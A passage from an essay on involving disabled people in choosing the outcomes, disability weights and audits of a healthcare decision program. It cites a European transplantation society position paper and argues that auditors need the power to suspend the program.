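Designers often consult disabled people after making the main decisions, when only the wording can still change. Disabled people would have more influence if they helped choose which outcomes the program counts, which weight sets define the disputed range, and which decisions should use no weights. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, argues that patients and the public should help decide where AI is used. It also notes that they may care about outcomes clinicians don't usually measure, such as the burden of care.

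A panel should include people with recent injuries, people who are doing badly, and people who need support to communicate. They won't all agree, and averaging their weights would hide the disagreement that the test is meant to find. For example, one member with paraplegia might give the condition a weight of 0.1 and another 0.5. The panel could instead widen the disputed range so that more patients make the choice for themselves. Before they set a range, members should also know that rating life with a disability more highly lowers the disability's weight, which makes preventing it look less important.

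Disabled people should also take part in audits, because they may recognise a proxy for disability that a programmer would miss, such as monthly bookings of adapted transport. Auditors need pay, access to the program's errors and referrals, and the power to suspend the program if it keeps ranking people like Jun too low. If they lack that power, a hospital could publish their findings without changing the program.
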